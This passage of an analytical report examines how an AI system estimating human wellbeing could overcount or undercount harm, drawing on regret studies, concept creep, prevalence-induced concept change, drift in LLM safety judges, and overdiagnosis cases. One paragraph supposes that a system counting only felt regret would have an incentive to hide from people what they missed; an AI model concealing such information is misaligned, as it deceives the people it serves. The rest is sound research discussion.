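Several of their explanations suggest that people exaggerate what they missed. The bad results of an action are limited to what happened, but the good results of an action never taken are "bounded only by the imagination". People also become more confident that they could have handled a challenge once it is in the past. Gilovich and his colleagues asked students how an extra course would affect a typical semester, and asked recent graduates how it would have affected one. The graduates thought it would have done less damage to their grades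 and social lives than the students did. Someone who looks back at a missed chance may similarly forget why it seemed difficult. An AI system that treated such regrets as accurate reports would overestimate how much flourishing people had foregone.

Later studies support only part of the pattern. Yeung (2021), in *Revisiting the temporal pattern of regret in action and inaction*, ran a preregistered replication with 988 people. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the published result as mixed in its entry *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*. Three of the original studies replicated with weaker effects, but the one that compared regrets from the past week with regrets from a whole life did not.

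Richardson and Gilovich (2023), in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, repeated that study with 2,600 visitors to a Chicago museum. When asked about the last few days, 42% regretted a failure to act more than an action. When asked about their whole lives, 49% did, compared with 84% in the original study. The shift was in the predicted direction but much smaller, and failures to act were still not the majority of lifelong regrets. Richardson and Gilovich suggest this may be because many visitors to the family museum were young and had less of a past to look back on, but they had no age data to test this.

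How often people have a regret is also different from how much it hurts. *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?* (Towers, Williams and colleagues, 2016) found that people reported more regrets about failures to act, but that regrets about actions were slightly more intense. It found no sign that regrets about inaction grew stronger with time. Kahneman had argued that long-term regrets about inaction are mostly wistful and not very troubling. He later tested this with Gilovich and Medvec in *Varieties of regret*, which found that regrets about actions mainly involved "hot" emotions such as anger, while regrets about inaction could involve either gentle nostalgia or real misery. A system that gave every missed chance the same weight would therefore overstate many of them.

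### Predicted regret

People also sometimes overestimate how much regret they will feel. *Looking forward to looking backward* (Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues, 2004) compared predicted and actual regret in four studies. Students overestimated how much more regret they would feel after narrowly losing a contest than after clearly losing it. Subway riders likewise overestimated how much more they would regret missing a train narrowly than missing it by a wide margin. The researchers think people fail to foresee how good they are at avoiding self-blame, so those who pay to avoid future regret may be buying protection they don't need.

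People don't always overpredict their regret. Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, reported that participants underpredicted it after losing a pricing game by a narrow or wide margin. In *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, people overpredicted their regret after a failed negotiation, but slightly underpredicted it when they got better marks than they had expected. These are also small disappointments. People may not get over a missed career as easily as a missed train, and nobody can run the equivalent experiment with whole lives. An AI system that relied on people's predictions would probably overestimate the regret from everyday near misses, but these studies don't show whether it would also overestimate the largest regrets.

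### Telling people what they missed

The system can count regret that someone feels now like any other distress. It should weight predicted regret by the chance that it will occur. If someone would feel regret only on learning what they had missed, and they will never find out, that chance is zero.

Suppose a woman who gave up the violin at 20 is content, with a wellbeing of 60 and a baseline of 50. A system calculates that her wellbeing would have been 80 if she had become a professional musician, and tells her. She regrets giving it up so much that her wellbeing drops to 45. Under the formula of Beckers and colleagues, telling her does 50 − 45 = 5 points of harm, whereas saying nothing would have done none.

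If the baseline were the best life she could have had, the system would count 20 points of harm before telling her anything and 35 afterwards. Telling her would still add 15 points, but the system could say that most of the harm was already there. Theories of wellbeing differ on which losses count, as they did in the case of the orphan in the monastery. A hedonist would count only the pleasure she missed, while an objective list theory could also count the lost achievement.

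Telling her could also help. If she takes up the violin again and reaches 70, the information has improved her life, so a system has much more reason to mention a chance that is still open than one that has gone. Even news of a lost chance may relieve someone who already wonders about it. *New psychology research uncovers a “hidden source” of regret* (Sanchez, 2022) describes research by Daniel Feiler and Johannes Müller-Trede, who found that people may feel less regret when they can see the option they gave up than when it remains uncertain or unknown. That finding is about people who know they made a choice, and may not apply to someone who has never thought about the alternative.

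In *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025), if an AI recommends a treatment when a better one was available, the missed result counts against using the AI only in proportion to the probability that someone finds out. In an invented example, patients' outcomes are worth 0.40 with the AI and 0.18 without it. Subtracting 0.25 for the missed results that people might discover reduces the value of using the AI to 0.15. The person deciding whether to use it would then do better to refuse, even though the patients would be healthier with it.

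The same missed results would cause no regret if people had no chance of discovering them. A system that counted only the regret people actually feel would therefore have a reason to hide what they had missed, much as Herbie hid the truth from Calvin. Asking people whether they want to know doesn't fully solve the problem, because the question suggests that there is something to regret. A system could ask everyone before it had looked for anything, so that the question would reveal nothing about any particular person's life.

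## When the threshold for calling something harm moves

A system with a fixed baseline can still count more harm if its threshold drops, so that milder shortfalls qualify. In the earlier example of 100 people, lowering the threshold from 15 to 5 adds the 18 quietly lonely people to the 10 in distress. Total harm rises by 60%, but the number of people counted as harmed nearly triples. If mild problems are more common than severe ones, a lower threshold will usually affect the number of cases more than the total harm.

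People's thresholds can move without anyone deciding to move them. Psychologists have described this happening over decades, in the meanings of words, and within a single laboratory session. It is less clear whether machines' thresholds also move this way.

### How harm words spread

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term *concept creep* for the gradual spread of harm-related concepts. A concept can spread vertically, to milder cases, or horizontally, to new kinds of case. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) illustrates both with bullying. In the 1970s the word referred to aggression between children that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone with less power. It later spread vertically to acts that were unintentional, happened once, or targeted someone of equal or greater power. It also spread horizontally to adults in workplaces,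 to shunning, and to behaviour online.

In the earlier formula, vertical creep would lower the threshold t, while horizontal creep would change the values v, so that a state once considered fine falls below the baseline. Bullying doesn't fit this neatly, because whether an act was repeated or aimed at someone weaker doesn't settle how much it hurt. A child whose classmate humiliates her once may suffer more than one who is mildly teased every week. If the definition of bullying no longer required repetition, it would then include this severe case without lowering the threshold for suffering.

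Haslam first argued for concept creep from six case studies: abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. Someone looking for concepts that have grown will probably find some, so the idea needed a more systematic test. Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam (2019) used computer models to track harm-related words in the abstracts of psychology articles since 1980. Such models infer a word's meaning from the words that appear near it, so a word that appears near a wider variety of words has probably broadened. Several had, including "addiction", which had spread from physical dependence on a substance to gaming and the internet. This is evidence about how psychologists write, and it doesn't show that ordinary people now feel harmed by things they would once have dismissed. Some concepts of this kind have also shrunk, since psychiatrists have narrowed or dropped some of their categories.

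People disagree about whether concept creep is progress. Defenders point out that broader concepts help people recognise suffering that others used to overlook. Critics reply that broader concepts turn everyday experiences into pathology and trivialise severe cases. Proposed causes include a growing cultural sensitivity to risk, a decline in violence that leaves room for concepts to expand to milder cases, new behaviour that needs a name, and political actors who stretch a concept to make an issue seem more serious.

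Part of this disagreement is factual, and a detailed model of people could help with that part. If the model showed that shunning at work typically left people 20 points below the baseline, adding shunning to the list of harms would correct an old mistake. But people who agreed on every such figure could still disagree about whether a 3-point shortfall counts as harm.

### Blue dots, threatening faces and unethical studies

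In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) ran seven studies with Harvard students to test directly whether milder cases take the place of severe ones as the severe ones become rare.

In the first study, participants saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, that ranged from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For some participants, the share then fell in steps to 6% by the 351st dot and stayed there. By the last 200 dots, these participants called in-between dots blue that they had called "not blue" at the start. Participants for whom the share stayed at 50% hardly changed their judgments.

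The table shows how the researchers varied this design. Every study also had a comparison group for whom the share stayed the same.

| Study | Participants | What changed for the test groups | Effect on the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Blue dots fell from 50% to 6% | Widened |
| 2 | 39 | The same, after a warning that blue dots would become rarer | Widened |
| 3 | 91 | The same, with instructions or payment to stay consistent for some | Widened |
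| 4 | 37 | The same, with a sudden drop for some | Widened |
| 5 | 22 | Blue dots rose from 6% to 50% | Narrowed |
| 6 | 48 | Threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% | Widened |
| 7 | 84 | Unethical research proposals fell from 33% to 4% | Widened |

In the third study, the researchers asked some participants to give the same answer if they saw the same dot again, and offered some of them a chance at a $10 bonus for consistency. The instruction alone didn't reduce the effect. The bonus made it smaller but didn't remove it.

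The last study comes closest to testing judgments about harm. Participants played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals for experiments. In one ambiguous proposal, researchers would give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a natural remedy for itching. As the clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

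Levari and colleagues suggest that, for this reason, people who work to reduce a social problem may fail to notice their own success. Suppose that in a group of 1,000 people, 100 have a shortfall of 30 and another 300 have a shortfall of 4. If the threshold is 5, only the first 100 count as harmed, and perceived harm is 3,000. A programme that helps half of them back to the baseline would cut the total to 1,500 if the threshold stayed at 5. If the threshold falls to 4, the other 300 people also count, and the total is 2,700. The number of people who count as harmed has risen from 100 to 350, even though the programme has halved severe distress.

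Each of these studies lasted one session, so they can't show that the same process drives concept creep over decades. Blue also has no correct boundary, so although the participants were inconsistent, nobody can say whether their first boundary was better than their last.

### Why rarity changes the boundary

One explanation is *range-frequency theory*, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed. It holds that people judge an item partly by its position between the lowest and highest items they have seen, and partly by its rank among them. In a simple version:

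J = w · R + (1 − w) · F

R is the item's position in the range, F is the share of items ranked below it, and w is the weight a person gives to the range. Suppose R and F have equal weight, the scale runs from 0 (very purple) to 100 (very blue), and people call a dot blue when J is above 0.5. If the dots are evenly spread, the boundary between purple and blue is at 50. When only 6% of dots come from the upper half, a dot at 50 is bluer than 94% of the others, so its J rises from 0.50 to 0.72 and the boundary moves down to about 35. Similarly, a mildly lonely person would rank among the worst off once severe distress had become rare.

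*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) describes later work by Levari that supports this account. When Levari extended the range of the rare category as its members became scarcer, the effect shrank or disappeared. This suggests that someone who still occasionally saw extreme suffering would be less likely to start counting mild cases as harm.

Range-frequency theory describes an automatic process that should apply to any judgment, but the effect doesn't appear everywhere. Albrecht and Spektor cite research by Devine and colleagues on judgments of body size. Young women's judgments shifted when thin bodies became more or less common, while young men's shifted with the prevalence of muscular bodies but not thin ones. The effect therefore also seems to depend on what people already care about.

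Another explanation involves the sequence of a person's own answers. Decades of research on tasks such as screening baggage had found that people are more likely to miss weapons or tumours when they are rare, which is the opposite of Levari's result. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues suspected that feedback explained the difference.

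They showed people online the same kind of dots, half of them blue for the first 200 trials and 10% for the next 400. Each person did the task once with feedback after every answer and once without. Among the 51 people in the analysis, the blue category widened without feedback and narrowed with it.

Their explanation is that people without feedback can monitor only how often they answer "yes". When blue dots become rare, they notice that they keep answering "no", suspect that they have become too strict, and compensate by answering "yes" more readily. People with feedback can also see their mistakes. When targets are rare, more of those mistakes are false alarms, so people become stricter.

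A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, partly confirmed this. People widened the category if they did the version without feedback first, but not if they had already done the version with feedback. Some training with known answers may therefore protect against drift for a while.

People who look for subtle distress are usually like participants who get no feedback. A radiologist may eventually learn whether a shadow was a tumour, but a counsellor who decides that a quiet client is mildly depressed may never find out if that was right, because the only check is what the client says.

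### Whether machines drift the same way

Albrecht and Spektor tested a small recurrent neural network, which retains some memory of recent inputs. The network received sequences of five numbers between 0 and 1 and learned to classify the last one as low or high, with the midpoint as the boundary. It was trained on 500 cases spread evenly over the range, then on 500 in which 90% of the numbers came from the lower half.

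Albrecht and Spektor then tested the network, without feedback, on 999 numbers, few of which were high. It identified only 61% of the high numbers, but 99% of those it labelled high were high. A network that behaved like Levari's participants would have identified nearly all the high numbers and mislabelled many others as high. They conclude that the network has the opposite bias, towards the common category.

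Their figures are weaker evidence for an opposite bias than they seem. If a tenth of the test numbers came from the upper half, there should have been about 100 rare cases, but the test had 161. The likely reason is the formula that generated the labels:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(x − 0.5)))

Here p is the probability that the number x gets the "high" label, so numbers just below the midpoint sometimes get it. By this formula, about 155 of the 999 cases would have the rare label, and about 62 of those would lie below the midpoint. A network whose boundary had not moved would miss those 62 and find 60% of the rare category. The test therefore gives good evidence that the network did not widen the category, but little evidence that the network narrowed it.

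We still have a general reason to expect systems trained for accuracy to favour the common category. Suppose lonely people send a certain kind of message three times as often as contented people. If half of all users are lonely, a user who sends one has a 75% chance of being lonely. If only 10% are lonely, the chance is 25%. A system that gives the most accurate yes-or-no answer would classify the sender as lonely in the first case and not lonely in the second. The people in Lyu's experiment who had feedback made judgments in a similar way.

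The system defines loneliness the same way in both cases, and only its estimate of who is lonely changes. If the system had the correct rate of loneliness, adding up probabilities would avoid this undercount, as it avoids the overcount from false alarms.

This is weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave. The network had a single hidden unit and judged one number at a time, and Albrecht and Spektor acknowledge that more complex systems might behave differently. A system that learned about harm from human writing could pick up the human tendency along with the concepts.

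Tests on large language models are more relevant, although none of the following repeats Levari's design. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three models numbered lists of sentences and asked which were toxic, offensive or hateful. The harmful share ranged from 5% to 50%. The models found a smaller proportion of the harmful sentences when such sentences were rarer, which is again the opposite of the human effect. But the harmful share differed between lists and did not fall over time. The models were also small (7 to 8 billion parameters) and old by late 2026.

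Judging sentences in a list rather than one at a time made a large difference in itself. One of the models, Llama 3, flagged 71% of the sentences in a collection when it judged them one at a time, although only 38% were hateful. In the longer lists, the share it flagged was much closer to the true share, but it often chose the wrong sentences.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, found that a model's threshold can move even when the rule and the comment stay the same. They asked models to rate the harm in 2,000 social media comments, first one at a time and then in random batches of 25. Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments when it saw them alone and 31% in batches, while Granite went from 59% to 43%. Two other models flagged about the same share either way. Even so, moving comments to different batches changed 13% to 16% of the decisions in each of the five smaller models.

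Standard accuracy checks could easily miss such a shift. Xie and Alanwar measured how well models rank harmful comments above harmless ones, using a common scale on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Gemma-4 scored 0.827 when rating comments one at a time and 0.835 when rating them in batches, so its ranking improved slightly even though its cut-off for harm moved a long way.

A model's own earlier verdicts can also influence its later ones. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on yes-or-no judgments about online comments, computer code and meals. After a run of earlier verdicts in the same conversation, the most common answer changed in 15% of the combinations tested. The effect was about twice as large for items the model was already unsure about. It isn't clear which way the verdicts moved, because Temkit defines the measure of bias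 one way and sometimes interprets it another. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) reports a related result: showing other agents' answers to models that grade answers changed their ratings of an identical answer, upwards for some models and downwards for others.

Language models' thresholds therefore depend on context, but the evidence doesn't show that models widen a category when examples of it become rare. A closer test would give a model a long series of cases in which severe distress gradually became rare, and compare its judgments of the same mild cases at the start and the end. Researchers would need to run the test with and without feedback, since feedback reversed the effect in people.

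### The widening of "AI safety"

Fearnley and Habli argue that concept creep has already affected how people use the word "safety" for AI. They start from safety science, the engineering discipline behind the standards for cars, aircraft and power stations. Its usual definition of safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Harm to health traditionally meant death, physical injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma.

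Fearnley and Habli find that researchers and regulators now count much milder effects as harm. Some researchers propose that safety tests for language models should cover users' emotional wellbeing. The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems that cause psychological harm but doesn't define psychological harm, and some scholars want to read the term broadly enough to cover general mental health. Fearnley and Habli classify these changes as vertical creep, and give systemic injustice and the risk that AI could cause human extinction as examples of horizontal creep.

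Part of the change comes from the technology. A power station can't talk to a lonely person, so its engineers had no reason to ask whether it made loneliness worse. Fearnley and Habli compare a definition designed mostly for older machines with recent writing about chatbots, and acknowledge that the context differs as well as the period. Their examples show that people now use the word "harm" for milder effects, but not that engineers in the 1970s would have excluded those effects if their machines had caused them.

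Fearnley and Habli think the expansion encourages developers to consider more of the ways a system can hurt people, and to state which harms they have tried to prevent. But they warn that if everything is a safety issue, the word "safety" could become useless in practice. They quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who compares the broader concept to asking the US workplace safety agency to also prevent discrimination and help laid-off workers. They take no position on whether the expansion is progress overall.

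### How human drift could reach a machine

An AI system with no tendency to drift could still acquire a lower threshold from the people who train it. Developers often teach a system what counts as harm by having people label examples. If those people gradually start to label milder cases as harmful, a system that learns to predict their labels will too, and the more accurately it learns, the more closely it will copy the change. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) lists this kind of rater drift among the well-documented effects in human essay scoring.

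Labelling could easily reproduce the conditions of Levari's experiments. Suppose a company's chatbot improves, and clearly harmful conversations become rare among the ones its staff review. The staff get little feedback about whether borderline conversations hurt anyone, and they begin to mark more of them as harmful. The company trains its next model on these labels, and that model avoids borderline conversations too, which leaves the staff with even milder ones to judge. Each model could match its labels almost perfectly while the threshold for harm kept falling.

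A change in written policy can move the threshold more directly. If a company adds "emotional wellbeing" to its definition of safety, a system that follows the definition will count more harm the same day, even if it has learned nothing new about people. OpenAI's estimates of distress among ChatGPT users depend on written guides of this kind, which the company expects to refine. Anyone with both versions of a policy can see what changed, but a gradual change in how people label cases may leave no record unless someone has kept old cases and asks people to label them again.

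This kind of drift could also lower the count. In Levari's fifth study, people narrowed a category when its members became more common. If a far more detailed model revealed a lot of hidden distress to the people who label its examples, they might get used to it and start to see the milder cases as normal.

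## Telling better detection from a changed definition

Suppose a system that used to find no harm among 100 people now reports a total shortfall of 500. In the earlier example, a finer model caused this by revealing that half of the people the old model had put at 60 were lonely. The system would also report 500 if someone raised the baseline from 50 to 65, because all 100 people would then be 5 points below it, even though the system had learned nothing new about them. And it would report 500 if everyone's wellbeing dropped from 60 to 45 while the baseline stayed at 50. Nobody can tell from the total alone which of these has happened.

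### Dividing a rise between two causes

A new version of a system may have both a better model and a different harm concept. Suppose the baseline rises from 50 to 60 at the same time as the finer model arrives, and there is no threshold. The table shows perceived harm for each combination of model and baseline.

| | Baseline at 50 | Baseline at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model (100 people at 60) | 0 | 0 |
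| New model (50 at 80, 50 at 40) | 500 | 1,000 |

Perceived harm rises from 0 to 1,000. An analyst can estimate how much of the rise comes from better detection by applying the changes one at a time, but the estimate depends on which change is applied first.

If the model improves first, it finds 50 people who are 10 points below the old baseline, so detection adds 500. Raising the baseline then puts each of them another 10 points short, so redefinition adds the other 500. If the baseline rises first, redefinition adds nothing, because the old model puts everyone at exactly 60, which is not below the new baseline. The better model then finds 50 people who are 20 points short, so detection adds the whole 1,000.

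Both orders are valid. Half of the 1,000 points appear only with both changes, because the higher baseline affects only the lonely people and only the new model can tell them apart from others. A company could therefore say that its new model found all the extra harm, while a critic using the same figures could attribute half of it to the new baseline.

An analyst who needs a single answer can average the two orders. Write H(M, b) for perceived harm with model M and baseline b, where 0 marks the old version and 1 the new one. Then:

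Detection = ½[H(M₁, b₀) − H(M₀, b₀)] + ½[H(M₁, b₁) − H(M₀, b₁)] = ½(500) + ½(1,000) = 750

Redefinition = ½[H(M₀, b₁) − H(M₀, b₀)] + ½[H(M₁, b₁) − H(M₁, b₀)] = ½(0) + ½(500) = 250

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed this kind of averaging in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. The shares always add up to the total, and they don't depend on which change is made first. But the 250 is only a convention, since redefinition actually adds either 0 or 500, depending on whether it comes first or second. It is more informative to report that the new model alone adds 500, the new baseline alone adds nothing, and combining them adds another 500.

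The order of the changes doesn't always matter. If both models put everyone below 50, raising the baseline from 50 to 60 would add 10 points per person, whether it came before or after the switch between models. If the threshold changed as well, there would be six orders to average and eight combinations to calculate.

The calculation also assumes that the value of 40 for lonely people comes from the existing harm concept. If the designers had to choose that value after the model found the loneliness, some of the 500 points credited to detection would depend on their choice.

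### Pain in newborn babies

Doctors once recognised much less pain in newborns than they do now, and most of the change came from better detection. According to *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia*, people believed for decades that newborns could not feel pain. As recently as the 1980s, 77% of newborns who had surgery to close a blood vessel near the heart received muscle relaxants either alone or with nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic. A muscle relaxant paralyses a baby without relieving pain, so it stops the crying and struggling that might have alerted the surgeon.

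*Discovering Pain in Newborn Infants* (Anand, 2019) describes a trial of this operation that Anand and two colleagues published in 1987. All 16 premature babies received nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant, and eight also received fentanyl, a strong painkiller. The babies without fentanyl had high stress hormone levels for up to 24 hours, needed more help with breathing afterwards, and had more complications.

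The trial was small, with sixteen babies, but Anand had other evidence. His 1985 doctoral thesis, *Metabolic and endocrine effects of surgery and anaesthesia in the human newborn infant*, describes hormonal responses to surgery that were larger but much briefer in newborns than in adults. It also covers trials with 36 and 13 newborns, in which stronger anaesthesia again reduced the stress response.

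None of this research changed what "pain" meant or how bad pain was. In the earlier formula, the value of being in pain stayed the same, but the probability that a newborn was in pain during surgery went up. The total rose because the concept turned out to apply to people many doctors had excluded.

Doctors' treatment decisions are a less reliable guide to what they believed. *Fetal Pain*, a recent review, notes that in the 1980s many clinicians cited the risks of opiates to justify withholding pain relief, without citing evidence that newborns felt nothing. Anand, Sippell and colleagues (1988), in *Does halothane anaesthesia decrease the metabolic and endocrine stress responses*, likewise attributed the common use of such light anaesthesia to fear of side effects. Some doctors may therefore have suspected that babies felt pain but thought the drugs were more dangerous. For them, the important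 finding was that the babies who received fentanyl recovered better.

Public pressure also mattered. Andersen (2020), in *To know where we came from*, gives as much credit to Jill Lawson, whose premature son Jeffrey had open-heart surgery without anaesthesia and later died. Recognising the pain did not guarantee treatment. Decades later, *A blinded randomised placebo-controlled trial investigating the efficacy of morphine analgesia* reported that babies in intensive care had an average of 10 painful procedures a day and received specific pain relief less than 25% of the time. Anyone who used painkiller use to estimate perceived harm would have badly underestimated it.

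### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

Better detection can also find many more real cases without revealing much more harm. South Korea began a national cancer screening programme in 1999. The programme did not include thyroid cancer, but clinics sold thyroid ultrasound as an extra for $30 to $50, according to The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*. Ahn, Kim and Welch reported in 2014 that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses in 2011 was 15 times the rate in 1993, while the death rate had stayed stable. They concluded that the problem was overdiagnosis.

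An overdiagnosed patient has a tumour that meets the medical definition of cancer, so the diagnosis is not a false alarm, but the tumour would never have caused symptoms or death. Researchers distinguish *overdetection*, in which tests find harmless abnormalities, from *overdefinition*, in which doctors lower the threshold for a disease without evidence that this helps anyone. The Korean epidemic was mostly overdetection.

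Park, Oh and colleagues (2016), in *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer "epidemic" in South Korea*, checked this in the medical records of 5,796 patients. Between 1999 and 2008, diagnoses rose from 6.4 to 40.7 per 100,000 people, and tumours smaller than 20 mm accounted for 94.4% of the rise. The share of patients whose cancer was found by screening went from 15% to 56%.

A real increase in disease could have produced some of these cases. But *Thyroid Cancer Screening in South Korea Increases Detection of Papillary Cancers* (2016) compared the country's 16 regions. It found a strong correlation between screening and diagnoses (0.77) and almost none between screening and deaths (−0.08). The estimate for deaths is very uncertain (−0.59 to 0.63), so on its own it can't rule out a sizeable effect.

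Differences between rich and poor are stronger evidence. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* found that people with high incomes had more screening and more thyroid cancer diagnoses, but people with low incomes had higher death rates. For lung cancer and stroke, the comparison diseases, richer people had fewer cases and fewer deaths. After public criticism of overdiagnosis, thyroid cancer diagnoses fell from 115.0 per 100,000 people in 2012 to 63.5 in 2015, with no noticeable change in deaths.

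In *Overdiagnosis of Papillary Thyroid Cancer*, Francis, Davies and colleagues (2026) tried to separate better detection from a real increase in the disease in the United States. Autopsies had shown that about 10% of people die with small papillary thyroid cancers, the most common type, without knowing it. Using a simulation in which the underlying risk rose by 1% a year, the researchers estimated that 72% to 94% of the papillary cancers diagnosed from 1991 to 2019 were overdiagnoses. Even when they assumed a rise of 3% a year, the real increase explained very little of the growth in cases. However, these percentages depend on counting only deaths as harm. A tumour that would have made someone hoarse for years without killing them counts as an overdiagnosis, even though removing it might have helped them.

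None of this required a change in the definition of thyroid cancer. The mistake was to assume that the newly found cancers were as dangerous as the ones doctors used to find. An AI system could make the same mistake with loneliness. Suppose it has learned from 10 people who sought help that loneliness puts a person 20 points below the baseline. A more sensitive version finds 90 more lonely people, whose shortfalls average 2 points. The true total shortfall is 380 points, but the system will report 2,000 if it gives everyone the old value.

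Overestimates like this can also cause harm. Nearly all the Korean patients received treatment. In an analysis of more than 15,000 who had surgery, 11% had damage to the glands that control calcium and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord.

Averages can mislead for a related reason, and Korean researchers have disagreed about one of them, the rate of death from thyroid cancer among patients diagnosed with it. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, found that this rate rose from 0.76 per 1,000 patient-years among patients diagnosed in 2013 to 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018. They asked whether doctors, now more cautious about diagnosis, were overlooking high-risk patients. Jung, Park and Kang (2025), in *Clarifying the misinterpretation of case-fatality rate as mortality in thyroid cancer studies*,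 replied that thyroid cancer deaths in the whole population had fallen from 1.06 per 100,000 in 2012 to 0.80 in 2018. Doctors were diagnosing fewer harmless cancers, so the patients they did diagnose were sicker on average. Jung and colleagues added that researchers had followed the later patients for less time, and that the risk of death is highest in the first year.

The reverse happens when a system starts to find milder cases. In the loneliness example, the average shortfall of the people it identifies drops from 20 points to 3.8, even though the original 10 people are as lonely as before. A developer who watched only that average would think users were doing much better.

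Researchers could recognise overdiagnosis in Korea because death records don't depend on ultrasound scans. Subtle distress rarely has such an independent check, so developers have to rely more on keeping the definition the same.

### Keeping the definition fixed

Unlike doctors, developers can save an old system and run it again. If they also keep the old definition and a set of old cases, they can fill in all four cells of a table like the one for the 100 people. The following tests change one thing at a time.

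| Test | What stays fixed | What changes | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescore old cases | Records and written definition | The system | Different detection, or a different reading of the definition |
| Repeat anchor cases | All relevant facts and the written definition | The system | A different harm concept |
| Swap definitions | Records and system | The written definition | An effect of redefinition |

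The written definition has to include the baseline, the threshold and a rule for valuing borderline states. If the definition is only "count serious distress", a new system can use a much lower threshold and still satisfy it.

If developers rescore old cases, changes in people's lives since the last count can't explain a different result. Developers should give the new system exactly the records that the old one had, to find out what it can detect in the same evidence. They can then add new evidence, such as voice recordings, and measure its effect separately.

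*Anchor cases* are cases whose correct answers people have agreed on in advance. The most useful ones for this purpose describe a person's state so fully that nothing is left to detect. For example, a case might say that a man feels mildly lonely for an hour each evening, dislikes the feeling, and is otherwise content. If the old system classified him as fine and the new one classifies him as harmed, better detection cannot explain the difference, provided both systems understood the description.

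A system that has seen the anchor cases in training may just repeat the agreed answers while its judgments of other cases drift. Developers should present the anchor cases in the same way each time, since the cases shown alongside them can affect a model's verdicts. People agree most easily about obvious cases, but a set that contained only severe suffering and perfect contentment would miss a change in the threshold between them.

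Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft applied the idea of a frozen definition to chatbots in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026). They argue that nobody can reliably identify psychological harm from a single reply, because it depends on the user and may develop over many conversations. So they chose to detect eight kinds of AI behaviour that might contribute to such harm, such as claiming to have emotions or encouraging a user to replace human relationships with the chatbot. Before building any detectors, they defined all eight, with examples and exceptions. A human annotator and a language model then used the same definitions to label replies.

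In the best detector, a simple classifier picked out suspicious replies and a language model then checked them. On replies the human had labelled, the detector found an average of 76% of the instances of each of the eight behaviours, and an average of 86% of its detections were correct. All the detectors performed worst on claims of emotion.

Even with fixed definitions, the count depended heavily on the detector. On the same 6,237 chatbot replies, the two-stage system flagged 14.9% for at least one behaviour, while the simple classifier flagged 37.8%. In a smaller sample from the same source, a human reviewer agreed with 97% of the two-stage system's detections and 66% of the simple classifier's, so many of the extra flags were probably false alarms. A company that switched between these detectors could report two and a half times as much risky behaviour, or much less, under the same definitions.

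A written definition can also be read in different ways. Akpinar and colleagues tested their detectors on conversations with the companion chatbot Replika. The language model on its own flagged 26.7% of the replies for claiming to have a physical body. Text between asterisks, which users and chatbots often use to narrate actions in a role-play, appeared in 77% of the flagged replies and 25% of the others. A chatbot that narrates a hug may be claiming to have arms or just telling a story. Akpinar and colleagues had left requests for role-play out of their training data, and they say that more human labelling is needed to decide whether the language model was right. That decision would fill a gap in the definition and change the count considerably.

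The study tests whether detectors can measure these eight behaviours reliably. Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show whether these are the right behaviours to measure, and they have not yet linked the behaviours to how users fare.

### Models that ignore a new definition

All of these tests assume that a system applies the definition it receives. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often don't. The study asked 13 models to judge whether users' requests were safe. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three built specifically for safety checks.

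The standard definition covered five topics, including self-harm and sexual content, and allowed neutral information about most of them. The researchers then wrote two altered versions. One declared every mention of self-harm safe and all sexual content unsafe. The other declared any mention of a listed topic unsafe, even a request for self-harm support resources. On a set of 779 requests in four languages, the new definitions required the judges to change more than 15% of their verdicts, but on average the judges changed only about 5%. When the researchers gave the judges no definition at all, their verdicts matched the standard definition about as well as when they had been given it, which suggests that they were mostly using a concept of safety they had learned in training.

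The judges could follow unfamiliar rules in general. When Alloula and colleagues told them that only mentions of ball sports were unsafe, most classified texts about sport and other harmless topics almost perfectly. When the researchers kept the altered safety definitions but replaced the labels "unsafe" and "safe" with "category 1" and "category 2", the judges made more than twice as many of the required changes. Accuracy improved in eight of ten comparisons but dropped from 68% to 49% in one of the others, so changing verdicts more readily doesn't always make a judge more accurate.

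These results are a problem for anyone who relies on freezing the written definition. Suppose developers leave the written baseline at 50, but their new model has learned a concept of harm that effectively sets it at 60. Perceived harm among the 100 people would rise from 0 to 1,000. Because the written definition hadn't changed, the developers would credit the whole increase to better detection, although the new model would have found only 500 at the old baseline. An anchor case could expose the error. If a description made clear that someone's wellbeing was 55, the old system would classify that person as fine and the new one as harmed.

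The results also make the test of swapping definitions harder to interpret. If the count barely moves when developers raise the baseline, the new baseline may affect few people, or the system may not have applied it. Developers can tell which by including cases whose classification must change under the new definition. They can also repeat the test with neutral labels in place of "harm". A large difference between the two sets of answers would suggest that the word triggers the model's own concept of harm.

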